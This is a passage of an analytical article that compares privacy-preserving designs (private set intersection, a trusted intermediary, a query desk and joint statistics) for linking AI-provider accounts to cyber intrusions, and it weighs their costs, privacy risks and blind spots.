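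The researchers tested this on hourly batches of logs that 54 institutions produced over a week in November 2023. In an average hour, 33 institutions took part and the longest list had about 144,000 addresses. The central computer, a server with 80 processor cores, took 170 seconds on average to find the shared addresses and 438 seconds in the slowest hour. The best earlier method would have needed days. But the trial used stored logs, and when Arpaci and colleagues wrote, the institutions were still sending CANARIE their logs unmasked.

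At this speed, companies could compare whole logs instead of only the addresses they already suspect. If the freight company had entered every outside address that logged in each hour, and the provider had entered the addresses behind its flagged accounts, the rented server could have matched in March, weeks before the stolen files went on sale. CANARIE's rule of three wouldn't work for this, because the match involves only one provider and one victim. A rule of two would expose any address that two of the companies had in common, so the provider would have to run a separate comparison with each company.

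The computing for that would be cheap. *On Deploying Secure Computing* (Ion, Kreuter and colleagues) describes a system that Google has used for years to measure whether people who saw an advert later bought the product. On a typical day, it made about 1,000 comparisons between each pair of companies, with around 100,000 entries on each side. Each comparison of that size cost 0.084 US cents, so a day's comparisons cost less than a dollar for each pair. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes another working system that uses the same double masking.

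No AI provider appears to have announced a similar system for matching accounts to intrusions. Advertisers already do this kind of matching, so legal risk and the lack of an obvious customer are probably bigger obstacles than the mathematics. Nobody yet pays an AI provider to find out which of its users carried out an intrusion, the way Google's advertisers pay to learn what their adverts achieve.

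### A trusted intermediary

Both sides could instead send their unmasked records to an organisation they trust. Its analysts could make the comparisons that PSI can't. They could see that the two scripts differ by one line, correct for mismatched clocks and ask either side a follow-up question.

The Global Signal Exchange (GSE) does something like this for fraud. Google helped to found the British non-profit, which launched in January 2025. Members share web addresses, domains, IP addresses and emails in real time, according to Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body and GSE member. In an example from PPC Land, a bank reports a fraudulent domain, after which an advertising platform can refuse adverts for it and a phone company can block the associated phone numbers.

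Identity Week put the exchange at over 320 million signals from 32 data providers in July 2025, and by May 2026 the total was above 700 million. About 60% of the signals members received were new to them. These figures are good evidence that companies will share through an intermediary, but they don't show how many of the signals were correct or stopped a fraud. OpenAI has some involvement through an anti-scam accord that it and 10 other companies signed in March 2026. The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord* describes the exchange as the accord's practical mechanism.

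GSE members can see one another's signals. That is acceptable when the signal is a scam website, which is public anyway, but it would be much less acceptable if the signal were the home address of someone whose account a classifier had flagged by mistake.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) proposed an "Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange", modelled on the GSE, in *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, a May report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In June, *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* called on governments to found one. AI companies and cloud platforms would pool signs of attacks by AI agents, including attacks that an agent splits between several companies' models. ISACs and national response teams would stay outside the exchange but supply indicators from their sectors and pass on its alerts. Evidence from victims would therefore arrive second-hand,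 often without the details needed for a convincing match.

The proposal's most ambitious idea is to place sensors where requests enter each AI company's systems, so that the exchange could watch for suspicious patterns in near real time. The idea comes from CRISP, a programme in which devices at American electricity companies automatically send network data to a central team. CRISP covers about 70% of the North American electricity market, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues take its success as a sign that the privacy problems can be solved. The comparison is weak because an electricity company's network data reveals far less about private individuals than the questions people ask a chatbot.

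Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that the exchange might handle chat logs, and that a break-in could expose users' data and show attackers how companies detect them. They suggest looking into ways to analyse records without pooling them, and testing the sensors with a few members first. A more limited exchange could accept only technical traces and leave the conversations with the provider. It would miss some matches, but a break-in would expose much less data.

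Companies may still hesitate to share records that make them look bad. In August 2026, a group of technology companies proposed SAFE, a scheme for sharing records of incidents involving AI agents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that SAFE has no formal legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but it is easier for a company to support a proposal than to hand over records that could be used in a lawsuit.

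### A query desk

A provider could also set up a desk that answers one question at a time. A responder would submit a trace, the time of the attack and some proof of the break-in. The provider would check who was asking, search its records and answer yes or no. If the answer was yes, it would preserve the records while the police or the victim's lawyers sought more through the legal process.

Microsoft's SesameOp investigation went roughly this way, although Microsoft already had a key that pointed to OpenAI. A desk would let a small security firm do the same without contacts at the provider. It could also handle inexact matches if the responder was willing to submit the whole script.

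A plain "no" would be misleading if the provider had already deleted the conversations, so the desk needs a third answer, "we no longer have records for that date". If the trace is an email address, a "yes" reveals that the address's owner uses the service, which an abusive partner or a foreign government might want to know. The desk could refuse to search for an email address unless the responder showed that it had appeared in an attack.

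The responder also has to reveal the trace to every provider it asks, and a victim may not want five AI companies to know that it was broken into. Cryptography can hide the question from the provider. Wang and colleagues mention that PSI already lets people check whether their password has leaked without revealing it to the server. But a provider that can't see the question can't tell whether it concerns a criminal's server or a journalist's home, so all it could do is limit how many questions each responder asks. For most intrusions, it is probably better to show the question to a desk that promises to keep it confidential.

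### Publishing only the totals

Policymakers who want to know how often attackers use AI need only the total number of matches, not which account matched which break-in. A small change to PSI reveals just that total. In the example, the company would shuffle 55, 28 and 30 before returning them. The provider would still see that one number was on both lists, but not which of its three traces had matched.

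Google's advertising system works this way and can also add up an amount attached to each match. Suppose a provider enters the server addresses behind its banned accounts, while a group of insurers enters one address and the encrypted loss for each break-in. The provider can add the losses for the matching break-ins without decrypting them, and the insurers decrypt only the sum. They might learn that 20 break-ins matched and cost $6 million in total. The number of matches would be the overlap that a capture-recapture estimate needs.

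The secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. If 10 of the 20 matches came from a shared VPN address that neither side had removed beforehand, nobody could tell afterwards. The two sides could let an independent auditor inspect a sample of the matches. They would also have to count each break-in once, even if it left five traces.

Totals can expose individuals too. If only one break-in matched, the sum is that victim's loss. The insurers could also find out whether a particular break-in matched by running the comparison again without it and seeing whether the count fell. Ion and colleagues suggest releasing the sum only if there are enough matches, leaving out unusually large amounts, or adding random noise to the result.

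### Which attribution questions can each design answer?

| Design | What it reveals | What it misses | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging hashes | Every trace the recipient can guess, including all IPv4 addresses | Anything that isn't identical | Which provider and account |
| Private set intersection | The matches and the length of each list | Anything that isn't identical | Which provider and account |
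| Trusted intermediary | Everything the two sides send, at least to the intermediary | Records from companies that don't take part | Which provider and account, and sometimes which person |
| Query desk | The trace to the provider, and a yes or no to the responder | Providers that nobody asks | Which provider and account, then perhaps the person through legal process |
| Joint statistics | A count and perhaps a sum | Anything that isn't identical, and which matches are wrong | How often attackers used AI |

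None of the five would identify a sponsor or find an attacker who ran an open-weight model privately.

How long providers keep records also limits all of these methods. A provider could keep a short list of technical traces from flagged sessions for longer and delete the rest of the text. But it would have to store those traces in a form that let it recover the originals, because Wang and colleagues require masking them with a fresh key for each comparison. If the provider reused an old key, a partner who took part in several comparisons could learn how much the lists overlapped.
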